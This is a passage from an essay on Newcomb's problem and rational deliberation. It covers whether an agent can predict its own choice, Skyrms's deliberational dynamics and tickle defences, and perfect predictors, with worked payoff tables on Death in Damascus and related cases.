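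If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining rather than examine your state of mind. If they ask whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you try to remember, as you might try to work out what another person thought. Moran applies the same distinction to action. An agent can predict its behavior from evidence, but when it is choosing, it answers "What will I do?" by asking what it has most reason to do. On this account, an agent that uses its act-credence as a reason reverses the proper order, since it needs reasons to arrive at the credence. Someone may act to prove her earlier prediction right, but her reason is then that she once made the prediction.

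Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, illustrate this with an example set in a guest house. The owner asks a guest whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it tomorrow. The guest can answer the first question by deciding and the second by forecasting. After a week of wrong forecasts, the owner instead asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. To a guest who is still making up his mind, the second question only repeats the first. Liu and Price therefore think Joyce's "need not" is too weak. In their view, a deliberating agent cannot go by the evidence, because it has stopped treating its choice as a matter for evidence.

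Liu and Price also compare deliberation to a system that is updating. While a satellite navigation device is recalculating, the old route is out of date and the new one is not ready. Similarly, suppose a detective, Marple, was 75 percent confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking about it. It would be misleading to report her credence as 75 percent, and nobody can yet give another figure. The comparison is meant to answer Hájek's complaint that act-credences would have to vanish when deliberation starts and return when it ends. It is imperfect because Marple has new evidence, while a diner choosing between red and white wine may have none. Liu and Price accept this and rely on transparency to explain the difference.

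Liu and Price argue that much of the remaining dispute is about the words "credence" and "agent". If a stored record counts as a credence, Marple still has hers while she is in the garden. Suppose someone carries a phone that predicts his choices from his purchases and restaurant bookings. If he and the phone count as one agent, that agent has an act-credence while it deliberates. Liu and Price prefer to say that the phone is not part of the agent, because it is not responsible for the decision.

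He can surely read on the phone that he will probably take both boxes, believe it, and go back to comparing the arguments. But he can't treat the forecast as an answer to the question he is deliberating about. Transparency explains why a forecast cannot replace a decision, but it does not seem to show that nobody can believe a forecast while still deciding.

### Planning around foreseeable failings

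Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks a puzzle remains when an act is hard to carry out. Her example, taken from Berislav Marušić, is someone considering running a marathon who has kept about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions. If the runner believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train, but if she believes she will keep going, she goes against her evidence. Vavova objects that Hájek, who sees no conflict between deliberation and prediction, leaves such people to choose between irrationality and giving up. She finds the problem urgent for women considering careers in philosophy, where women hold under 17 percent of full-time posts by the estimate she cites.

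Vavova's proposal depends on what is up to the agent. Suppose the runner always keeps her resolutions but can enter the race only by winning a lottery, with a 30 percent chance. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the runner should not view them alike, because she can decide to keep training but cannot decide to win a lottery. If she bets against herself, she treats something that is up to her as if it were not. Her record still matters, just as the difficulty of quitting matters to a smoker, who is likely to plan badly if he ignores it. So Vavova holds that deliberation complicates prediction without crowding it out.

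She leaves open whether the runner is entitled to more confidence than her record suggests, which would break the usual rule that credences should match known chances, or whether the runner's record is weaker evidence than the lottery odds, even though the figures are the same. Vavova also says that deliberation complicates prediction only to the extent that the act is hard to do. One-boxing takes no training or endurance, so learning that 99 percent of similar people take both boxes gives the agent little reason to think it would fail if it tried to take one. The figure is better evidence of which arguments such people find convincing.

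White accepts that a forecast of the choice one is now making is irrelevant to that choice, but thinks forecasts of one's later choices can matter. Suppose you ought to call your mother on Mother's Day and speak kindly, but you know from experience that you will probably say something cruel. White thinks you may have good reason to send an email instead. Marušić would call this "epistemic evasion", because you are predicting what you should be deciding. White replies that you can admit you would be responsible for your cruelty and still doubt that a resolution made now would last through the call.

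White does not let people use their failings as an excuse. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret sooner or later, so he tells it now, when it will get a laugh. This may be better than betraying her later for nothing, but the laugh was never a good enough reason to betray her. White's rule is that a reason can support a second-best plan only if it does not conflict with the best one. Pierre's wish for a laugh conflicts with keeping the secret. Sparing your mother's feelings is an acceptable reason, since it is also why you should call and be kind. White is less sure about Patty, who is giving up smoking but keeps her last packet to save $10 in case she relapses. Her reason, saving money, doesn't conflict with quitting, but keeping the cigarettes makes quitting less likely.

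An agent in Newcomb's problem can't plan in this way once the Predictor has filled the boxes, because she has only one choice left to make. Before then, planning could be very profitable. Suppose she expects to take both boxes tomorrow, and can pay $5,000 today for a lock that will keep her from opening the transparent one. If the Predictor will see the lock and forecast one-boxing with 99 percent reliability, she can expect $985,000 after paying for the lock, compared with $11,000 without it. Even a causal decision theorist should buy the lock, partly because she predicts that she would otherwise take both boxes.

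### A predictor that has never been wrong about this agent

An agent can more easily think itself an exception to statistics about similar people than to a record of its own choices. Suppose the Predictor has forecast 1,000 of this agent's choices and got every one right. As long as the agent does not know the present forecast, this record only supports a high value of r, and the agent can still decide either way.

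The case is harder if the agent can see the million in the box and so knows that the Predictor forecast one-boxing. Advocates of both decision theories would mostly tell the agent to take both boxes. But an onlooker who knows the Predictor's record will expect the agent to leave the $1,000. On Joyce's account, the agent may set that record aside, decide to take both boxes, and conclude that the Predictor has made its first mistake.

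This seems partly right, since the record gives the agent no reason to forgo the $1,000 and does not stop it from deciding to take the money. But Fernandes points out that being entitled to act against a prediction does not weaken the evidence for it. Until the agent decides, it should suspect that something, such as an argument it hasn't considered yet, will lead it to take one box. If a friend asks what it will do, it should say that it will probably take one box.

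How much a decision should change an agent's confidence about what it will do depends on how reliably it carries out its decisions. Joyce assumes that a free agent gives an act a probability of 1 once it has decided on it, so the decision outweighs any record. Real agents sometimes change their minds at the last moment. Suppose that the two acts were initially equally likely, that the forecast is wrong once in 1,000 times, and that the decision fails to match the act equally often. If the errors are independent, a forecast of taking one box and a decision to take both cancel out, and the agent should give itself only an even chance of taking both. If its decisions fail only once in a million times, the chance rises to about 99.9 percent.

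## The view that self-prediction belongs in the calculation

An agent that trusts the Predictor and notices itself leaning toward one choice has evidence about what is in the opaque box. Some decision theorists think the agent should use this evidence like any other. It calculates what each choice is worth, sees which one it now favors, adjusts its credence about the forecast, and calculates again. The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out the best-known models of this procedure in the 1980s. The models assume, as Spohn and Levi do not, that a deliberating agent may have a credence about what it will choose.

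### A causal agent that keeps recalculating

One of Skyrms's rules compares each act with the status quo, which is the average of the acts' expected payoffs, weighted by the agent's current credence that she will perform each act. An act worth more than the status quo gains credence in proportion to the difference. A larger value of the constant k makes each adjustment smaller. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general formula, which becomes very simple for a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem.

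The status quo is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p), because the agent gets the extra $1,000 only if it takes both boxes. Two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so it beats the status quo by 1,000p. One-boxing is worth less than the status quo and gains nothing. Rescaling the two act-credences so that they still add up to 1 gives

new p = kp / (k + 1,000p)

With k = 1,000 and a starting value of 1/2, p runs through 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on towards zero. If r = 0.99, the box-credence falls along with it:

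| Round | Act-credence p | Box-credence q | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 0.500 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.337 | $336,667 | $337,667 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.255 | $255,000 | $256,000 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 0.206 | $206,000 | $207,000 |
| 98 | 1/100 | 0.020 | $19,800 | $20,800 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.010 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

As the agent becomes surer that it will take both boxes, it also becomes surer that the Predictor foresaw this. Its expected winnings therefore fall from about $500,000 to $11,000, although the contents of the boxes haven't changed. Two-boxing stays exactly $1,000 ahead of one-boxing throughout, so self-prediction changes the expected winnings but not the ranking of the two options.

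The formula adds 1,000/k to 1/p in each round, so p falls towards zero from any positive starting value. With k = 1,000, an agent that starts out 99 percent sure it will one-box is just under 50 percent sure after one round. The value of k affects only how quickly p falls. Getting from 1/2 to 1/100 takes 98 rounds when k is 1,000, 10 rounds when k is 100, and 9,800 rounds when k is 100,000.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, points out that under many other rules, including one that Skyrms called Bayes dynamics, an agent that starts with p at 0 or 1 stays there. An agent certain that it will one-box would therefore remain certain, even while calculating that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. By contrast, under the rule above, p would drop from 1 to 1/2 in the first round when k is 1,000.

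### Choices that undermine themselves

Richard Jeffrey called an act ratifiable if it still looks best when one supposes one has decided on it. For a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable, because an agent that has decided to take one box still values two-boxing at $1,000 more. In some other problems, no act is ratifiable.

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a case called Death in Damascus in 1978. A traveler in Damascus meets Death and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects to find her, and she survives only if she is in the other one. Suppose his forecasts are 99 percent reliable and she is 90 percent sure she will go to Aleppo. The calculation is the same as in Slezak's variant with boxes X and Y. It gives her a 0.108 chance of survival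 in Aleppo and a 0.892 chance in Damascus, so she should stay. But if she becomes 90 percent sure that she will stay, the two figures swap and she should go.

Skyrms's rule lets her change her mind gradually. If survival is worth 1 and k is also 1, her credence in going to Aleppo falls from 0.9 to about 0.53, then to 0.51, and settles at one half, where both cities look equally safe. The resting point is the same wherever she starts and whatever k is, but she doesn't always reach it. With k = 0.1 she overreacts, and her credence eventually swings between about 0.89 and 0.11 forever. For these payoffs, this happens whenever k is below about 0.25. Khan avoids the problem by assuming, as Skyrms and Huttegger do, that credences change continuously rather than in jumps.

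At the resting point of one half, the traveler gives each city an even chance of being safe, which is all a causal decision theorist needs to compare them. But she also thinks she has only a 1 percent chance of surviving, because Death is 99 percent likely to be wherever she ends up.

Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, constructed a version of Newcomb's problem in which a causal decision theorist faces a similar loop. The Predictor may already have filled the opaque box on the basis of a forecast, or may be waiting to see what the agent does before filling it. A Metapredictor, who has an excellent record of foreseeing both of them, tells the agent that one of two things is true:

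- The agent will take both boxes, and the Predictor will act afterwards.
- The agent will take only the opaque box, and the Predictor has already acted.

If the agent expects to take both boxes, it should think that its choice will determine what goes into the opaque box, and so has a reason to take only the opaque box. If it expects to take one box, it should think that the contents are already fixed, and so has a reason to take both. Bostrom concludes that a causal decision theorist goes back and forth "ad infinitum", while a naive non-causal theorist takes one box and gets the million.

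Gradual changes in credence give this loop a resting point too, although a lopsided one. Suppose that the agent trusts the Metapredictor completely and that the Predictor's forecasts are 99 percent reliable. The agent's credence that the contents are already fixed then equals p, and the causal payoffs are:

- one-boxing: 990,000p + 1,000,000(1 − p)
- two-boxing: 991,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 these come to $995,000 and $496,000. Two-boxing is worth more only when p is above 0.999. The agent therefore settles on being 99.9 percent sure that it will take one box, because taking both would lose it $999,000 if its choice affects the contents and gain it only $1,000 if not.

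### Where deliberation should stop

At these resting points, the agent's calculation no longer favors either act. It is not obvious whether an agent should deliberate until it reaches such a point, or what it may do once there.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from Piaf's maxim, named after the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. He first uses a version of it against evidential decision theory. In his example, Mary types her choice into a computer and then sees what is in the boxes before she gets the money. Beforehand she prefers to take one box, but she knows that whatever she sees, she will then prefer to take both.

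Causal decision theory can also violate the maxim, as in an example that Arntzenius takes from Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1 percent chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 8.9. But he also thinks that if he presses, there is a 90 percent chance that he is a psychopath, and that if he does not, there is no chance. Once he is sure that he will press, pressing is worth −89. If he becomes sure that he won't, it is worth 10. Egan offered the case as a counterexample to causal decision theory because he considered pressing plainly irrational. *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which trained philosophers with no background in decision theory strongly agreed with him.

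Arntzenius would have Johnny raise his credence in pressing a little, recalculate, and continue until his own rules require no further change. Pressing and not pressing are equally good when the chance that he is a psychopath is 1/11, so his credence in pressing should end up at 10/99, or about 10 percent. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 and 10/110, which do not make the two options exactly equally good.) For Arntzenius, the decision consists entirely of having the right credences at the end of deliberation. He does not mean that Johnny should press with a probability of 10 percent, because people rarely have a suitable chance device, and setting one would be a different decision with infinitely many options. Decision theory then evaluates an agent's credences about its acts rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is "odd, to say the least".

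Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a resting point exists, as long as there are finitely many acts and situations and the rule never turns a tiny change in credence into a sudden jump. But there may be more than one, in which case the starting credence matters. Suppose that a benefactor rather than Death waits wherever he expects the traveler to go, with a gift worth 2 in Aleppo or 1 in Damascus. If his forecasts are 99 percent reliable, any starting credence in Aleppo above 0.33 will lead her to Aleppo, and any lower one will leave her in Damascus with the smaller gift. Arntzenius regards this as unfortunate for a supposedly ideal agent, so he treats the step-by-step process only as a "crutch" for showing that resting points exist. In his view, an ideally rational agent is always already at a resting point, and no other resting point would be worth more to it, so in this example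 the agent goes to Aleppo.

Joyce reaches a similar process from a different principle. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (2012), he argues that Egan goes wrong by making agents choose before they have processed all the available information about what their acts will cause. Johnny's first figure of 8.9 leaves out what he can learn about himself from his leaning towards the button. Once he takes that into account, he reaches the point where pressing and not pressing are worth the same. Khan reads Joyce as holding that every act is then permissible, even though only a mixture of them is ratifiable.

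Joyce treats the significance of regret differently from Arntzenius. In a 2009 talk, Joyce distinguished two rules against choosing an act that one knows one will regret. The strong rule always forbids this, so it rules out both of Johnny's options. The weak rule forbids it only when there is an alternative that one would not regret, so it rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem but permits either of Johnny's options. Benjamin Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's approach, and argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015) that in many of these cases Arntzenius's proposal depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility.

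Real agents cannot always keep recalculating until nothing changes. Huttegger reports that a 2019 paper by Brad Armendt allows a rational agent to stop early if it must, for example because thinking takes time and effort. Stopping early can change the choice in unstable problems, since Johnny would press if he had to stop after his first calculation. In Newcomb's problem it makes no difference to a causal decision theorist, who prefers two-boxing after every round.

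### Whether self-knowledge makes an evidential agent take both boxes

An evidential decision theorist who follows Skyrms's rule and keeps r at 0.99 becomes almost certain to take one box. One-boxing has an expected payoff $979,000 higher than two-boxing, so with k = 1,000 the act-credence rises from 0.5 to 0.999 in one round. But Jeffrey, who created the modern form of evidential decision theory, wanted it to recommend two-boxing, and he hoped that self-prediction would make it do so.

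Jeffrey first proposed that a rational decision must be ratifiable, meaning that acting on it must have at least as high an expected value as any alternative, given that the agent has made that decision. If the agent has decided to take one box, the million is 99 percent likely to be there. If the Predictor forecast the decision rather than the act, the million is just as likely to be there even if the agent's hand slips and picks up both boxes. Two-boxing is then worth $991,000 and one-boxing $990,000, even by the evidential formula, so the decision to take one box is not ratifiable. This reasoning fails if the Predictor also foresees slips. An agent that decided on one box but took both would then probably find the opaque box empty, and one-boxing would be ratifiable. Jeffrey later came to see the requirement as problematic, although Joyce finds his worries unconvincing.

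Ellery Eells proposed a more ambitious argument, known as the tickle defence. Suppose that the agent feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the Predictor has put the million in the box, and at no other time. An agent that feels the tickle knows that the million is there whichever choice it makes, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. If it feels nothing, they are worth $0 and $1,000. The tickle "screens off" the choice from the box, meaning that someone who knows about the tickle learns nothing more about the box from the choice. Actual tickles of this kind are rare, but Eells thought that a rational agent's knowledge of its own motives would do the same job:

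1. Some earlier state of the agent causes both the forecast and the choice.
2. In a rational agent, this state can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires.
3. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the earlier state from its choice.
4. So the choice gives it no further evidence about the box, and it should take both.

The second step is the most doubtful. Khan notes that Eells assumed the earlier state does not change the agent's decision rule in any way that matters. But a Predictor could do very well just by finding out whether each agent follows evidential or causal decision theory, in which case the agent would have to know its own rule as well as its motives.

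David Lewis accepted that the argument works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he objected that decision theory should also guide people who cannot quite tell how strong their desires are, or whose choices have other influences. Huttegger replies that one could make the same complaint about causal decision theory, since few people can identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and an agent cannot follow either without access to the beliefs and desires that go into the calculation.

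Huttegger objects that Eells never made clear how the agent comes to know its motives. They might be the ones it starts with, or they might emerge as it deliberates. Jeffrey held that the motives it ends up with are the ones that count. But an agent needs some way of reaching the end of deliberation, and Skyrms showed that it may not arrive at the answer Jeffrey and Eells expected.

### Two models of an evidential agent's deliberation

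An evidential agent's choice depends on the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. At r = 0.99 the difference is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. One-boxing has the higher expected value as long as the difference exceeds 0.001, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 is $1,000, the amount the agent gains by also taking the second box. The agent will therefore take both boxes only if self-knowledge almost eliminates the difference.

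Skyrms assumed that the gap is widest when the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as it becomes certain of either choice. For illustration, let the gap be 3.92p(1 − p), which is 0.98 when p is one half. An agent that starts there sees a large advantage in one-boxing, so p rises. But the gap narrows as p rises, and at p = 0.99974 it is down to 0.001. If p went any higher, two-boxing would look better and p would fall back. The agent therefore remains nearly sure of taking one box but, as Skyrms put it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It becomes a committed two-boxer only if p starts below 0.00026.

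In this model the starting credence determines the outcome, and most starting credences do not lead to the one Eells wants. He responded by adding an urgency to act, which makes the agent avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that haste is a further preference, which evidential decision theory would normally count among the agent's desires. He also doubts that haste alone favors two-boxing over one-boxing.

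Huttegger drops the assumption that the gap depends on p. In his model, the two conditional probabilities move towards each other for as long as the agent continues to learn about its own motives, whichever way it is leaning, and once they meet they do not separate again. The act-credence still moves towards whichever choice currently has the higher evidential payoff. To see how the two processes interact, suppose that the gap halves in every round and that p follows Skyrms's rule with k = 1,000:

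| Round | Gap | Choice that is ahead | Act-credence p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.98 | One-boxing, by $979,000 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.49 | One-boxing, by $489,000 | 0.9990 |
| 10 | 0.00096 | Two-boxing, by $43 | 0.9995 |
| 12 | 0.00024 | Two-boxing, by $761 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 0.00012 | Two-boxing, by $880 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | Two-boxing, by $999 | 0.11 |

The agent first becomes almost certain that it will take one box, then turns toward two-boxing. In Skyrms's model it would have stopped at the turning point, because the two choices are equally good there. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent should stop thinking just because two payoffs are equal, when its choice still seems to carry information about the box.

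If the gap closes, this agent ends up in the same place whatever its starting credence and however fast it adjusts. If the gap stops closing at 0.01, one-boxing remains $9,000 ahead, so the agent takes one box. Huttegger accepts that this can happen, because deliberation may fail to uncover everything relevant, most obviously when the agent believes that the Predictor knows more than the agent does about how the agent makes decisions. He says that such an agent does not act with "integrity", because it thinks that something besides its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses affects what it does.

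This exception may cover the standard problem. An agent who is unsure what it will do and faces a Predictor who has been right about nearly everyone has good reason to think that the Predictor understands its decision-making better than it does. Neal's conditions also exclude Huttegger's process, since they do not let the agent's deliberation alter r. Huttegger's agent can end up certain that it will take both boxes and that the Predictor foresaw this, so it need not conclude that the Predictor is incompetent. But it no longer believes that it would probably have found the million by taking one box, and the evidential argument for one-boxing rested on that belief.

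In one version of the model, the two conditional probabilities always add up to 1. Both end at one half, and the agent takes both boxes while thinking there is an even chance of finding the million. Huttegger calls this result an artifact of the simplification. When he lets the two probabilities vary separately, the agent still takes both boxes, but its final credence that the million is there depends on further assumptions.

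Khan tested the model on a version of Death in Damascus in which survival is worth 10 and the journey to Aleppo costs 1:

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

A causal decision theorist who deliberates as Joyce recommends settles on a credence slightly below one half that they will flee. (Khan gives 0.474, but these payoffs and 99 percent reliability yield 0.449.) For an evidential agent, the choice depends on the sum of the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that the agent flees and the probability that Death is there given that the agent stays. Staying is better if the sum is above 0.9, fleeing if it is below, and the two are equally good if it is exactly 0.9.

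Khan thinks the two probabilities would most plausibly meet halfway, since the agent has no reason to trust one more than the other. With a reliable Death they start at 0.99 and 0.01, so their sum stays at 1 and they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, and the agent becomes certain that it will stay. It already preferred staying before it began introspecting, so the introspection has made no difference. To match the causal decision theorist, the two probabilities would have to take some other route and meet at exactly the right point and moment, which Khan regards as contrived.

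This difficulty doesn't arise in Newcomb's problem because the agent's preference depends on the difference between the probabilities, not their sum, and introspection reduces that difference. Khan's result counts against a general reconciliation of the two theories, but it doesn't show that the evidential agent chooses badly in Damascus. Some people will prefer a definite decision to save the fare over permanent indecision.

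### Spohn's argument that causal theorists should take one box

Jeffrey and Eells hoped that self-knowledge would turn evidential decision theorists into two-boxers, whereas Spohn came to think that it should turn causal decision theorists into one-boxers. He writes in *Dependency Equilibria* that he had been a "fervent defender" of two-boxing since 1978. He argued for one-boxing in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012).

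An ordinary decision model represents the effects of an act but leaves out its causes. Spohn's reflexive model also represents how the agent's decision situation, meaning its beliefs, desires and intentions, causes the act. In Newcomb's problem, that situation can also cause the forecast. A causal decision theorist can then compare a situation that leads to one-boxing with one that leads to two-boxing. At r = 0.99, the first is worth $990,000 and the second $11,000. The evidential calculation gives the same figures, but here they measure effects, because the agent's decision situation helped determine whether the million was put in the box.

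Spohn applies the same reasoning to the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire will pay you $1,000,000 if at midnight you intend to drink, the next afternoon, a toxin that would make you ill for a day. The money arrives before you are due to drink, so by then you have no reason to do it. Knowing this, you may be unable to form the intention. Spohn argues that drinking the toxin can be rational, and in a working paper he extends the approach to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

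The argument is convincing if the agent can settle its state of mind before the Predictor examines it. A firm intention would then be as effective as a lock on the transparent box, and would cost nothing. The argument is less convincing once the boxes are full. The state of mind the Predictor examined is now in the past, and the agent can still reconsider and collect another $1,000. The best reply is to deny that reconsidering would be a fresh decision. Viger and colleagues give this reply when they compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs its follow-through. They consider Spohn's reasoning the only earlier one-boxing argument directly relevant to their own.

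An agent that treats its choice as still open can't easily use that reply. If it arrives at the boxes certain that it will take only one, and then recalculates by Skyrms's rule with k = 1,000, its credence that it will take one falls to one half after a single round. Spohn's causal decision theorist can remain a one-boxer only by treating the choice as settled and stopping the calculation.

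## Whether a perfect predictor leaves anything to choose

When the Predictor sometimes errs, every cell of the payoff matrix has some probability. If r = 1, the two cells in which the choice and the forecast disagree have none:

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 (never happens) |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 (never happens) | $1,000 |

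If the predictor is perfect, the agent seems to be comparing $1,000,000 with $1,000, and one-boxing looks obviously right. A two-boxer can answer that the other two payoffs still matter, because they are what the agent would have won by choosing differently. Or perhaps the agent has nothing to compare, because its earlier state settled the choice before it reached the boxes.

### From 99 percent to certainty

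If certainty changes the problem, one might expect the calculations to change abruptly as r reaches 1. They do not:

| Reliability r | One-boxing, evidential value | Two-boxing, evidential value | Evidential lead of one-boxing | Causal lead of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.999 | $999,000 | $2,000 | $997,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.999999 | $999,999 | $1,001 | $998,998 | $1,000 |
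| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000 |

Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that it is irrational to treat a Predictor that is certain to be correct differently from one that is merely very reliable. He attributes this difference in treatment to a well-documented cognitive illusion. A likely candidate is the certainty effect. People will usually pay more to raise a chance from 99 to 100 percent than from 50 to 51. Ahmed takes one box himself, but his argument challenges one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Anyone who would take one box at r = 1 but both at r = 0.99 needs a reason for the difference.

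Even when the predictor is fallible, a causal decision theorist can give the $1,001,000 payoff far more weight than her probability of winning it. If her act-credence is 0.5, so is her box-credence, and she gives the payoff a weight of 0.5 in valuing two-boxing. At r = 0.99, her credence that she will win it is only 0.005. The weight measures how likely it is that the million is in the box, so it stays at 0.5 when r rises to 1. It may still seem absurd to count a payoff that she is then certain nobody will ever win, but if a weight of 0.5 was reasonable when her credence in winning was 0.005, it should remain reasonable when that credence falls to 0.

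### A Predictor that will not err and one that could not

A person can be certain that a prediction is right without believing that it had to be right. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Jordan Howard Sobel's *Puzzles for the Will*, Fischer (2001) calls a Predictor inerrant if it is never actually wrong and infallible if it is necessarily correct. Ahmed's "infallible" Predictor is inerrant in Fischer's sense. Fischer would take both boxes if the Predictor is inerrant and one box if it is infallible. He once thought that Nozick had suggested this distinction, but he accepts Sobel's correction that Nozick never explicitly discussed it.

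Suppose the agent takes one box and finds the million. The two-boxer says that the agent would have won $1,001,000 by taking both. This can be true if the Predictor is inerrant, because an inerrant Predictor is never wrong but would have been if someone had chosen differently. An infallible Predictor could not have been wrong, so if the agent had taken both boxes, the million would not have been there.

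The dominance argument is therefore hard to set up against an infallible Predictor. Spencer and Wells define dominance by comparing options across states, each of which must be compatible with every option. If the Predictor could not have been wrong, "the million is in the box" is incompatible with two-boxing, so it cannot be one of the states. This depends on the Predictor being unable to err, which no value of r can express.

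Sobel agrees with Fischer about inerrant Predictors but not about infallible ones. He adds that, by his own principle of practical reasoning, Fischer should have said that any choice made before an infallible Predictor is rational by default. This might follow if the agent treats the past as fixed. If the million is there, one-boxing is the only act that fits the past, and if it is missing, only two-boxing does. Either way, the agent has no alternative that could have been better.

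A fatalist would go further and say that the agent cannot choose at all, because the forecast cannot be false and nobody can change it after it is made. The usual reply is that the fatalist misplaces the word "must". It must be that if the Predictor forecast one-boxing, the agent takes one box, but it does not follow that the agent must take one box. Similarly, it must be that all bachelors are unmarried, yet a bachelor can marry. The reply is incomplete, because a bachelor can change his status while nobody can change yesterday's forecast. The agent can do otherwise only if, had it done so, the forecast would have been different. Anyone who defends the agent's freedom this way when the Predictor is infallible has to give up the premise that the million would have been there whichever choice the agent made.

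The same difficulty arises for a Predictor that works from causes. Sobel argues that people cannot do otherwise if earlier states have always determined their acts and both the past and the laws of nature would have been the same whatever they did. He thinks free will is compatible with a weaker determinism in which every state has an earlier cause, but the chain of causes need not go far back. A choice at noon might have a cause at 11:30, which has a cause at 11:15, and so on, without the chain ever reaching 11:00. Fischer doubts that this will reassure people who worry about causes from before they were born. Weaker determinism also helps little with Newcomb's problem, because if the Predictor examined the agent at 10:00, nothing it saw was part of this chain, and its perfect record would be hard to explain.

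### Reasoning only about the matching cells

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, regard both one-boxers and two-boxers as rational and trace their disagreement to different assumptions. Two-boxers assume that a correct forecast "could have been made wrong" by a different choice. One-boxers assume that the Predictor would have anticipated that choice too, so they compare only the two cells of the payoff matrix in which the choice and the forecast match.

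Fourny and his co-authors extend the one-boxers' assumption to games in which players move in turn. They look for an outcome that everyone can know in advance without this knowledge giving anyone a reason to prevent it. In one example, Peter can stop the game, leaving both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate or cheat:

| Outcome | Peter | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Peter stops | 0 | 0 |
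| Peter trusts, Mary cooperates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary cheats | −1 | 2 |

Game theorists usually reason backwards from the last move. Mary would get 2 by cheating and only 1 by cooperating, so she would cheat, and Peter therefore stops. In the other approach, the players consider which outcome they could both foresee. If they both knew that the game would end with Mary cheating, Peter would stop and she would never get to cheat, so they rule that outcome out. Peter is then left with 0 if he stops and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her, and she cooperates.

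The outcome that survives this elimination is called the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium. Fourny and colleagues prove that there is exactly one in every finite game where players see all earlier moves, chance plays no part and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. In another of their games, two players take turns choosing whether to take a growing pot, which ends the game, or leave it for the other. By backward reasoning, the first player should take $1 at once. In the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, if the referee has five dollars, both players leave the pot until the first player can take all five.

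The difficulty arises once Peter has trusted Mary, because she can then get 2 instead of 1 by cheating, just as an agent facing a full box can take another $1,000. On this theory she rules out cheating because Peter would have foreseen it and not trusted her, so she would have no move to make. But that follows only if Peter could not have been wrong. If he merely happens to be right about everyone, she can still cheat, and if she did, he would have been wrong about her. Fourny and his colleagues describe the dependence between choice and forecast as statistical. Two-boxers already accept that dependence, but they deny that the opaque box would have held something else if the agent had chosen differently, and a perfect record of prediction does not refute this.

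### Whether the decision came earlier

One can also deny that the agent decides anything at the boxes. If its state when the Predictor examined it already settled what it would do, it made its decision before then, and taking one box or two only carries that decision out. This view is attractive because it gives both camps the same advice. Even a causal decision theorist wants to become a one-boxer before the examination, and neither camp has any advice to give once it is over.

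The same reasoning applies to the earlier decision. If an act is not a decision whenever an earlier state settled it, then in a deterministic world the agent's resolution to take one box was not a decision either, because a still earlier state settled that. The view requires at least one real decision before the examination but includes no reason for treating that decision differently. It also leaves out that an earlier state can lead to an act through deliberation. A chess program's move follows from its code and the position on the board, but the program arrives at the move by comparing alternatives. Likewise, an agent at the boxes may have a settled disposition and still have to work through the arguments before acting, since it can't find out which disposition it has by waiting.

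The view does fit an agent that really has settled the question, for example by locking the transparent box. That agent has only one option left, and this would still be true if the Predictor had r = 0.99 or if there were no Predictor.

### Whether causal dominance is a sound principle

If the Predictor is merely inerrant, the two-boxer can still appeal to causal dominance, since the choice has no effect on what is in the boxes. Spencer and Wells take both boxes but reject the principle. In their main counterexample, which they call the Semi-Frustrater, an agent presses a white or a black button and receives the contents of the box of that color. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects her not to choose and left the other empty. She gets an extra $5 for pressing with her right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half her brain, and it is 90 percent reliable about right-handed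 presses and only 50 percent reliable about left-handed ones. For either button:

| Hand | Pays if the $100 is in that box | Pays if it is not | Chance of the $100 if she does this | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $105 | $5 | 10% | $15 |
| Left | $100 | $0 | 50% | $50 |

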